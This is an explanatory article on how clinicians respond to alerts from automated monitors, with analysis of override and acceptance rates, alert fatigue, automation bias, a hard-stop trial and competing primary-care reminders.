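# How people respond to multiple alerts from automated and AI monitoring systems

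## Alerts, the freedom to decline them, and how responses are measured

An automated monitor continuously checks cases or actions and sends a person an alert, or flag, when something may need attention. Hospitals use monitors to look for dangerous drug combinations and for patients whose condition is worsening. Companies use them to detect intruders on their networks, and software developers use them to halt an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) before it takes a risky step. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as a warning whenever a doctor orders a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Others calculate a risk score with a statistical model, and some recent ones pass the case to a language model for comment.

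Most research on how people respond to alerts comes from medicine. The alerts there are part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, often inside the health record. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a hospital where the monitors at 66 adult intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in one month. It also describes primary-care clinicians in the US veterans' health system who received over 100 alerts a day. No one can deliberate over each of so many alerts, and in most settings recipients don't have to, because they are free to decline them.

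### What counts as declining

The easiest way to decline an alert is to ignore it. This works for passive alerts, such as a line of text beside a drug order, which require no response. A person has to view or dismiss an interruptive alert before continuing work, so declining it takes at least a click. Some systems also prompt for a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A hard stop blocks the action and leaves the person no simple way to decline.

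Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, similarly considered only alerts that left clinicians free to choose their response. They counted non-response, limited response and dismissal as overrides.

How easily people can dismiss an alert also affects how they read it. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One doctor saw being able to close an alert easily as a sign that it was less important: "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" Another said that having to give a reason at least made doctors skim the text.

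The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. After this year's amendments, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing places most AI-based medical devices, including decision-support software, under the later date.

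### Counting acceptances and overrides

The acceptance rate is the share of alerts whose recommendations the person follows. The override rate is the share that the person dismisses or does not act on. In principle the two add up to 100%, but both depend on what researchers treat as evidence of a response. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, whether or not the patient then got the test or vaccine.

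The definition of an override can greatly change the measured rate. Park, Chae and colleagues studied drug alerts that appear passively beside the order in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. In earlier work, they used only system logs, counted an override whenever the order stayed unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), they read the patients' records for 382 alerts and also counted an override when a doctor dropped the order and then placed the identical one for the same patient within 48 hours. In the logs, 182 of these alerts counted as not overridden. After the review, only 27 were still not counted as overrides, and the rate was 92.9%.

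That figure does not describe the department as a whole. The researchers picked 20 alerts that doctors often override, sampled overridden and other cases in nearly equal numbers, and used a different drug database from the earlier study's. The reclassification of the same 382 cases is more reliable, and it showed that many doctors who seemed to have heeded an alert had only postponed their original decision.

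An appropriate override is a dismissal that expert reviewers judge correct for that case. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, physicians, pharmacists and nurses drew up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and published research, then compared the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending largely on the type of alert.

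Reviewers do not always agree. Their agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Poly and colleagues found values of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that reported kappa. In Seoul, it was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded correctly. The passive alerts there did not record doctors' reasons, so the reviewers had to guess them. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category.

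### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor can be accurate by ordinary standards even if most of its alerts are false. Suppose it checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a real problem. Its sensitivity, the share of real problems it flags, is 90%, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag, is 95%. It will then flag 90 of the real problems and 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, which is 495. Of the 585 alerts the recipient sees, 90 are true, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is about 15%.

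The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the problem is among everything the monitor checks. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When real problems are rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. In the table, one feature of the example changes at a time.

| 10,000 cases | Real problems | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
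|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Problem ten times as common | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| Problem a tenth as common | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Cutting false alerts from 5% to 1% of harmless cases triples the value of each alert, while catching every real problem barely changes what the recipient sees. But makers of clinical software have a reason to err towards more alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that said developers hesitated to remove warnings because they feared liability if a patient came to harm without one. Each unnecessary warning takes up the clinician's time.

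### When one alert is worth checking

Whether to look into an alert is a small decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is true, *B* the benefit of acting on a real problem, and *C* the cost of checking. The person pays *C* whether or not the alert turns out to be true, and gains *B* only if it is. Checking is therefore worth *pB* − *C* on average and ignoring the alert is worth nothing, so checking pays when

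*p* × *B* > *C*

In the example, *p* is 90/585, so the benefit of finding a real problem has to be more than 6.5 times the effort of one check. If a check takes two minutes, the recipient spends an average of 13 minutes for every real problem found. That is worth doing to catch a fatal drug reaction, but not a missing entry in a form.

The chance *p* depends on what the person already knows. A doctor whose patient has taken the same two drugs together for years has good reason to set *p* well below the average for that warning, and the most common override reasons in Poly's review are of this kind. *C* varies too, since a two-minute check is a greater burden when other patients are waiting than on a quiet afternoon. The rule also relies on the check being conclusive, and a hurried one may not be.

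A high override rate can therefore be correct. Someone who checked all 585 alerts and judged every one correctly would still decline the 495 false ones, an override rate of 85%. If the benefit is too small to justify checking at all, the right rate by this reasoning is 100%, and the monitor's design is at fault.

The same 85% override rate can also come from a much worse way of responding. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may use probability matching, which means responding about as often as responding has been useful in the past. A recipient who could not tell the alerts apart and acted on a random 15% of them would act on 90 alerts, of which only about 14 would be true. This recipient would miss about 76 of the 90 flagged problems that the careful reader caught, yet both would have the same override rate.

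Park and colleagues sorted the cases from Seoul by whether the alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was right.

| 382 drug alerts | Response right | Response wrong | Could not be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded correctly to 92.4% of the alerts, and 340 of their 355 overrides were justified. But they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. That exact fraction is unreliable because there were so few relevant alerts and agreement between reviewers was weak. It is still plausible that doctors often override relevant alerts, and an overall rate of correct responses would hide this because nearly all the alerts were irrelevant ones that doctors rightly declined.

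### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Clinicians and researchers commonly blame wrong overrides on alert fatigue. Here the term means a lasting fall in appropriate responses, attributed to too many alerts or too few relevant ones, but definitions vary. PSNet describes busy workers who become desensitised to warnings, while Newton and colleagues treat fatigue as a mental state that behaviour only partly reveals. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review, found that many publications on bedside alarms describe fatigue loosely or give no formal definition.

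Ancker and colleagues separated two explanations for why people fail to respond to alerts, which other writers often combine. In cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful alerts among useless ones. In desensitisation, people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Both can happen at once, but their effects should differ. Overload should make people accept fewer alerts when many arrive together or when the work is complicated, even if the alerts are new. Desensitisation should make people respond often to an alert when it is first introduced and less often over time, even if it arrives alone.

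Overload and desensitisation also call for different remedies. A hospital would reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts or lightening the work around them, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance so that they seem new. Redesigning alerts when the problem is overload misdirects effort and may give staff more to read. PSNet defines alert fatigue as desensitisation, but much of its advice suits overload better, such as dropping inconsequential alerts, tailoring the rest to the patient, and letting only severe ones interrupt.

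The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed described both overload and desensitisation. One reported up to ten different alerts in a single encounter and said it was hard to tell which ones to stop for. Another had become more careful for a while after a mistake, then went back to clicking through the boxes. A third doubted that new colours or fonts would help for long, because an alert that appears 20 times a day soon becomes familiar. These are recollections from a small group, with no record of what the doctors clicked. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations against records of primary-care visits and found support for overload but none for desensitisation.

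The interviews also suggest that speed may not be a reliable sign of fatigue. Several doctors dismissed familiar alerts at once and did not feel tired by them. Ambiguous alerts that took effort to interpret wore them down. A quick dismissal may be competent pattern recognition, and a long pause may mean careful thought or confusion.

### Automation bias, the opposite error

People can also follow an alert that they should have declined. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, and its simplest form is accepting wrong advice. The Seoul table includes eight errors of this type, in which the alert was irrelevant and the response was wrong. None of them counted as an override, so the doctors had followed a warning that did not fit the patient. The records cannot show whether they did so because they trusted the software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act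 names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

More accurate monitors may shift the balance of errors toward accepting wrong alerts. Newton and colleagues suggest that doctors may process AI-based alerts as superficially as the old ones and accept them automatically because most are right. This is conjecture, because as far as the researchers knew, none of their interviewees had used AI-based alerts.

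Accepting alerts without reading them can be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *B* the benefit of acting on a true alert, *H* the harm of acting on a false one, and *C* the burden of checking. Accepting an alert unread is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average, while checking first is worth *pB* − *C*. Checking is better only when (1 − *p*) × *H* exceeds *C*. If 95% of alerts are true, the harm of a wrong acceptance must be more than 20 times the burden of a check. Below that level, a busy person does better on average by clicking "accept" every time, despite being wrong about once in 20. So neither a rising acceptance rate nor a high override rate is enough to show whether people are using good judgement.

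### How researchers have measured fatigue

Ray and colleagues looked in systematic reviews for criteria for recognising alert fatigue, assuming that reviews of a whole literature would have had to settle on some. They found 22 reviews, with searches up to 2024, that reported at least one measure related to alerts. Only one contained an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a stated test for whether it is present, and that definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

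The reviews mostly reported what is easy to count. Twelve gave the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. These counts are approximate, because Ray and colleagues rated most of the reviews as medium in quality and did not check how far they drew on the same underlying studies, but the gap between twelve and three is wide enough for the pattern to hold.

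To show why this matters, they cite a study in which drug-interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They argue that general fatigue should push override rates to similar levels for every type of alert. Doctors in that study may instead have underestimated this one type of warning, perhaps because of its design. If so, it would be better to make the severity of the interaction clearer than to narrow the conditions that trigger the warning, because narrower conditions could suppress warnings that patients need.

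Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people engage with alerts. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. One advantage over the override rate is that this measure counts justified dismissals as appropriate responses.

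The proposal still has two difficulties. First, it assumes that fatigue takes time to build up. If a new system sends ten alerts per patient from the start and overload sets in on the first day, the baseline is already low and no fall will follow. Second, the overall rate of appropriate responses can stay high even when doctors override every relevant alert. In the Seoul data, it would have dropped only from 92.4% to 89.0% if the doctors had overridden all 28 relevant alerts instead of 15. A measure meant to detect danger to patients would have to track the relevant alerts separately.

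It would also need experts to read patient records, once for the baseline and again later. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and ruled out manual review as unfeasible. They used repetition as a proxy, treating a second alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year as probably uninformative.

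## Drug-safety warnings in prescribing software

According to PSNet, much of the research on alert fatigue concerns the software doctors use to order drugs. This software warns them about unsafe doses, known allergies and harmful drug interactions. The warnings follow simple rules, which helps explain why there are so many and why doctors dismiss most of them.

### From order to override

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes drug ordering at the Seoul hospital where Park and colleagues later reviewed 382 alerts. The doctor selects a patient, confirms the diagnosis, searches for a drug, and enters the route, dose and duration. Doctors usually repeat this for several drugs before finalising the order. Meanwhile, the software checks each drug against a commercial database of rules, which the supplier updates monthly. It looks for interactions with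 the patient's other drugs, compares the drug with the patient's allergy list, and compares the dose with set limits. Other rules cover pregnancy, age, existing diseases and duplicate prescriptions.

When an order matches a rule, the software shows a warning. The doctor then changes or cancels the order, or overrides the warning and lets the order through. In Seoul, the warning is a line of text under the order, coloured red, orange or blue according to how serious the problem is. But most of the alerts in the 69 studies covered by *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) interrupted the doctor's work.

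*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined six intensive-care units at a US teaching hospital. Staff could override medication alerts without explanation or choose a reason from a short list that included "Will monitor", "Patient tolerated before" and "Inaccurate warning".

### Why the rules fire so often

The number of checks grows faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and an eleventh drug adds ten more. Any of these pairs may be in the interaction database.

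Many systems also use little information about the patient. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes basic systems, which match the drug against the allergy list and related drug classes, from complex ones, which also consider allergy tests and drugs the patient has since taken safely. Rules based on drug classes produce many warnings about drugs with only a small chance of causing a reaction, and doctors are more likely to accept a warning that names the exact drug.

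The allergy list is often wrong. Staff record ordinary side effects as allergies, and entries are hard to remove. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite a negative skin test. Of the 55 who came back within a year, 20 had the allergy entered again without good reason. In the intensive-care units, someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Another warning appeared for a patient with a listed heparin allergy because heparin and the new drug both contained salt water.

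When staff override an inaccurate allergy warning, the error behind it usually stays in the patient's record. Rehr and colleagues examined 48 allergy warnings that staff had dismissed as inaccurate, and reviewers agreed with 40 of the dismissals. Staff corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care. The others could trigger the same warning at the next order. Fear of liability also gives developers a reason to leave warning rules switched on.

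### How many warnings doctors override

The often-cited range of 49% to 96% for override rates comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, who found only nine studies that reported them. More research has not narrowed the range. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

Rehr and colleagues report that the override rate for drug interaction warnings alone is usually about 87% in the literature. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found a pooled average of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a hospital can't assume that its own rate is near 80%. The two estimates draw on different sets of studies, so the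 lower pooled figure doesn't show that doctors have become more receptive.

Some of the variation arises because researchers count different things. The outpatient figures come from a study by Nanji and colleagues, as summarised in HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*.

| Setting and type of warning | Warnings counted | Override rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US outpatients, many types | 157,483 | 52.6% | HealthExec |
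| Teaching hospital and 36 primary-care practices, allergy | 158,023 | 81.1% | Légat and colleagues |
| Two university hospitals, interactions and allergy | 2,455 | 92.9% | Légat and colleagues |
| Five-month review of patient charts, all types | 13,719 | 93.5% | Légat and colleagues |
| Seoul hospital, passive warnings, many types | 2,706,395 | 61.9% | Cha and colleagues |

The two lowest override rates each have a partial explanation. A third of the outpatient warnings concerned duplicate drugs, and Poly and colleagues give an override rate of only 28.6% for these warnings, compared with 77.4% for allergy warnings in the same study. The Seoul rate comes from system logs, which miss cases where a doctor drops an order and soon places it again.

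Override rates have also risen in some places. Légat and colleagues cite a study by Topaz and colleagues of two large US medical centres, where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted therefore fell from 16.7% to 12.4%, a drop of about a quarter. Légat and colleagues also cite a study in which the override rate rose from 68.6% of 105 allergy warnings in 2001 to 81.2% of 420 in 2006.

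These figures are consistent with desensitisation but don't prove it, because the doctors, drugs and allergy lists also change over a decade. If allergy lists accumulate wrong entries, the warnings become less useful and a rising override rate may be justified. Cha and colleagues accounted for turnover among doctors by including only those who had placed orders in every month of their 18-month study. The average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The researchers did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so the increase could reflect either fatigue or experience with the system.

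The rate at which clinicians accept warnings can also stay steady over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

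Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings when the patient had taken a painkiller of this kind before, and 912 of 949 (96%) for all other patients. The comparison is observational, and the accepted warnings may differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that clinicians were using what they knew about the patient. It does not show whether they were right to treat past use as reassurance.

### How many overrides are right

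PSNet holds that the vast majority of drug warnings are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should therefore ignore most of them. Expert reviews of overrides support this view much more strongly for some types of warning than for others. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in four US studies, two led by Nanji and two by Wong, as listed by Poly and colleagues.

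| Type of warning | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – |
| Interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | – | 27% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | – | 57% | 14.3% |
| Dose | – | – | – | 43.9% |

Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss allergy and duplicate-drug warnings, so a hospital that wants fewer alerts can start by cutting these, as Poly and colleagues recommend. But AHRQ, the agency that funds PSNet, notes that most overrides of warnings about age and kidney function were inappropriate in the inpatient study too. That study covered nearly 340,000 overrides, all from a single institution with an older, home-built system.

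The figures for drug interactions vary too widely to support either view. The wards and warnings differed between studies, and the criteria probably did too. Opposing schools of thought among reviewers are an unlikely explanation, because the research teams overlapped. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an equally wide range across the interaction studies in their review, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

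Rehr and colleagues show how much judgments about overrides depend on the reviewers' criteria. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of harm from the interaction, however rare that harm was. All 15 interaction overrides in their sample were inappropriate by this standard. Most involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the researchers acknowledge that staff may have thought the warnings inaccurate because intensive care units already monitor patients closely. Reviewers who asked whether the risk was acceptable under close monitoring might have judged some of these overrides appropriate.

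This small sample also produced the 0% at the bottom of Poly and colleagues' range for interactions. It included only overrides for which staff had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning", about 1% of all overrides in the units, so it does not represent interaction overrides in general.

"Will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert, raises a similar problem. When monitoring is the recommended response, the override can be appropriate, but only if someone then monitors the patient. Poly and colleagues note that the studies could not confirm that doctors had done so. They give the example of digoxin, a heart drug. If a doctor adds verapamil and nobody checks the level of digoxin in the blood, the combination can seriously harm the patient.

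### Dangerous warnings among the rest

Even if most overrides are sensible, doctors may still dismiss many of the warnings that matter, as they seem to have done in the Seoul sample. In the Nanji studies, doctors overrode 60.2% of interaction warnings for outpatients, and reviewers judged 88% of those overrides inappropriate. That makes about 53 inappropriate overrides and 40 acceptances per 100 warnings. If all 40 acceptances were right, 93 warnings deserved action and doctors dismissed 57% of them. This is a rough minimum, because if some acceptances were mistaken, fewer warnings deserved action and the share dismissed was higher.

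For inpatients, the same calculation suggests that doctors missed at least 44% of the important interaction warnings and 13% of the important allergy warnings. It assumes that the overrides experts reviewed were typical and that the experts were right, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap is large, and doctors seem to have missed a much smaller share of the important allergy warnings even though they overrode more allergy warnings overall.

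Doctors also seem to override the most serious allergy warnings less often. In one study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 46% of inpatient warnings about definite anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill. In another study of the same years, they overrode 83% of inpatient allergy warnings in general. Reviewers judged 83.9% of the anaphylaxis overrides appropriate, which leaves about seven inappropriate overrides for every 100 warnings, a lot for a reaction this dangerous.

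Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm than appropriate ones. In the intensive-care study of 2016–2017, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for kidney warnings (30.8 versus 0) and narrowest for dose warnings (17.6 versus 11.1). Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care.

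These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of responding better to alerts. Reviewers call an override inappropriate partly because the patient was at risk, so inappropriate overrides will have some association with harm by definition. Sicker patients may also require more difficult prescribing decisions and have longer stays. Evidence on clinical outcomes is limited, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured them.

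Critics of alert overload often have in mind the case of Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease. In July 2013 he was in a children's hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) says he swallowed half a cup of pills and hours later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

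PSNet attributes the overdose in large part to colleagues' advice to the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The physician Robert Wachter, who later wrote a book prompted by the case, asked the nurse what she had been thinking when she gave the boy 39 pills. She said she had thought he was a good kid for taking them all, and then she began to cry.

One case can't show how often this happens, and people know about this one because it went so badly wrong. But it adds to the two explanations of alert fatigue, because a doctor who follows colleagues' advice to ignore alerts need not be overloaded at that moment or worn down by years of pop-ups. New staff can learn the habit before they have seen enough warnings to judge them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) likewise describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that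 true alerts are missed. After the alert, the nurse still had a chance to stop the error because she had the pills in front of her.

### Taking away the freedom to decline

Hospitals can make it harder for doctors to dismiss warnings about dangerous prescriptions. Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for interaction, kidney and age warnings, whose overrides reviewers most often judged inappropriate. Hard stops prevent some of these overrides but also obstruct doctors who have good reason to override a warning.

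Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this trade-off in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a statement from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The pair was therefore among the strongest candidates for a hard stop.

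In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) report randomly assigning 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists phoned the prescriber about the risk of combining two drugs, as they had done before. In the other group, the software blocked the second drug. Prescribers saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts, so the block was nearly a hard stop.

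The researchers counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinicians involved | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Desired response | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians in the alert group were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in odds. The share of cases in which they reordered it fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The ten-minute window also somewhat overstates the alert's effect, since a case in which the doctor reordered the drug after 15 minutes would still count as a success.

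The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. So the warning became less effective over time even though it was hard to dismiss. It is unclear from the trial's records whether prescribers gave the alert less attention or learned how to get past it.

The researchers also checked every month for patients whose necessary treatment was delayed or missed, and they found four in the alert group. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the risk serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical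 because it was so sure the alert would work that it did not want to withhold it from the control group.

The four patients were among only 52 whose orders had set off the alert. Nobody had counted the bleeds that the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar leave open whether it did more good than harm.

Other alerts have changed prescribing without obvious harm. Almost all the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported improvements there too. The review identifies the Pennsylvania trial as an exception, along with a study of heart surgery in which following an alert's advice to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics led to more wound infections.

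By the time the trial's results appeared in 2010, the Pennsylvania hospitals were relying on pharmacists again. When a prescriber ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the order. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received the combination, which was sometimes the right treatment, such as for people with HIV.

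## Reminders that compete within one primary-care visit

A drug warning usually concerns the order a doctor is placing, but in primary care, reminders about recommended care often appear together when the doctor opens a patient's record. They may recommend a flu vaccine, a cancer screening and a blood test for diabetes. All of them can be correct, but the patient has usually come about something else and the visit has to end on time, so time spent on one reminder leaves less for the others.

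### Choosing alerts when time is short

The rule that checking pays when *p* × *B* > *C* treats each alert on its own. When several alerts share a fixed amount of time, the doctor also has to compare them. If an alert takes *t* minutes to deal with, its expected benefit per minute is

*p* × *B* ÷ *t*

The doctor should start with the highest-value alert and work down until time runs out. Suppose a doctor can spare five minutes for the four reminders below, which appear on the screen in this order. The units of benefit are arbitrary.

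| Reminder | Chance it applies (*p*) | Benefit if it does (*B*) | Expected benefit | Minutes (*t*) | Expected benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the type of asthma | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Flu vaccine | 60% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Overdue kidney test | 50% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Drug to prevent a stroke | 35% | 80 | 28 | 4 | 7 |

The best use of the five minutes is the stroke drug followed by the kidney test, which gains 33 in total. A doctor who works from the top of the screen finishes the first three reminders in four minutes and gains 11.9. That leaves one minute for the reminder that matters most, which needs four.

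Now add a fifth reminder that takes one minute and has an expected benefit of 6. It beats the kidney test and takes its place, so the total rises from 33 to 34. A reminder worth 6 on its own has added only 1, because the value of an extra alert is its own benefit minus the benefit of whatever it displaces. If it displaces something more valuable, the patient is worse off than without it. (When single alerts take up much of the available time, a strict ranking can leave minutes unused, and another combination may do better.)

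The kidney test was worth doing until the fifth reminder appeared, although neither the test nor the patient had changed. A lower acceptance rate among doctors who receive more alerts can therefore reflect sensible priorities. But the ranking assumes that the doctor already knows how useful each alert is, and finding out also takes time. If each reminder takes 15 seconds to read, five irrelevant ones take 75 seconds even if the doctor declines them all.

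### Reminders and drug alerts in New York

Ancker and colleagues looked for signs that reminders compete within a visit, using records from a network of safety-net health centres in and around New York City. They studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners from January 2010 to June 2013. Over 430,803 visits, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders, about three per visit, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

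The researchers calculated each clinician's average acceptance rate and compared clinicians with one another, using a statistical model to hold other measured differences constant.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders five points higher | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
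| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher | 39% to 164% higher |

The first two results fit cognitive overload, but the result for repeats has a partial explanation that doesn't involve attention. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. If clinicians never accepted a repeat and treated all other reminders as before, raising that share to 31% would lower the average acceptance rate by 7%. They did accept some repeats, so the actual effect is smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the 10% drop.

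The finding that workload made no difference is limited by how Ancker and colleagues measured workload, which was by the number of patients and visits per year. That measure separates busy clinicians from part-time ones, but it doesn't show how rushed a particular visit was, and the records held no information about time pressure or interruptions. A part-time doctor with ten-minute appointments would count as having a light workload.

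Overload does not explain the last row of the table, where clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted far more reminders. If alerts competed for attention, these clinicians should have accepted fewer. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference between clinicians was responsible, such as some having more patients who take many drugs. Timing may also play a part, since a reminder usually appears when the clinician opens the record and a drug alert appears later, during ordering. Without the statistical adjustment, the difference in acceptance was small enough to be due to chance, so the result depends heavily on how the model separates drug alerts from the other signs of a complicated patient.

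The drug alerts were a weak test of overload because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for the rate to fall. Acceptance was lower for repeated alerts and for sicker patients, but neither difference remained statistically significant after adjustment. Clinicians who received more reminders accepted slightly more drug alerts, again the opposite of what overload predicts. The largest difference was between nurse practitioners, who accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, and physicians, who accepted 0.2%.

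Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation with reminders that the network introduced during the study. Only six had been in use for at least six months and had reached enough clinicians for the test. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder for people over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

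This is weak evidence against desensitisation. The six reminders were new, but the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. Someone who has learned to click through pop-ups in general may treat a new one the same way from the first day, in which case there would be no decline to detect.

### Whether a fourth reminder helps

If each added reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the average number of reminders accepted per visit rises up to the third reminder and falls from the fourth onwards, whatever the starting rate. For example, if a visit has three reminders and the clinician accepts each 20% of the time, the average is 0.60 acceptances. A fourth reminder lowers the rate to 14% and the average to 0.56. A fifth lowers the rate to 9.8% and the average to 0.49.

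The result is sensitive to the size of the drop, though. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptances if the rate drops 18% each time | Drops 30% | Drops 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

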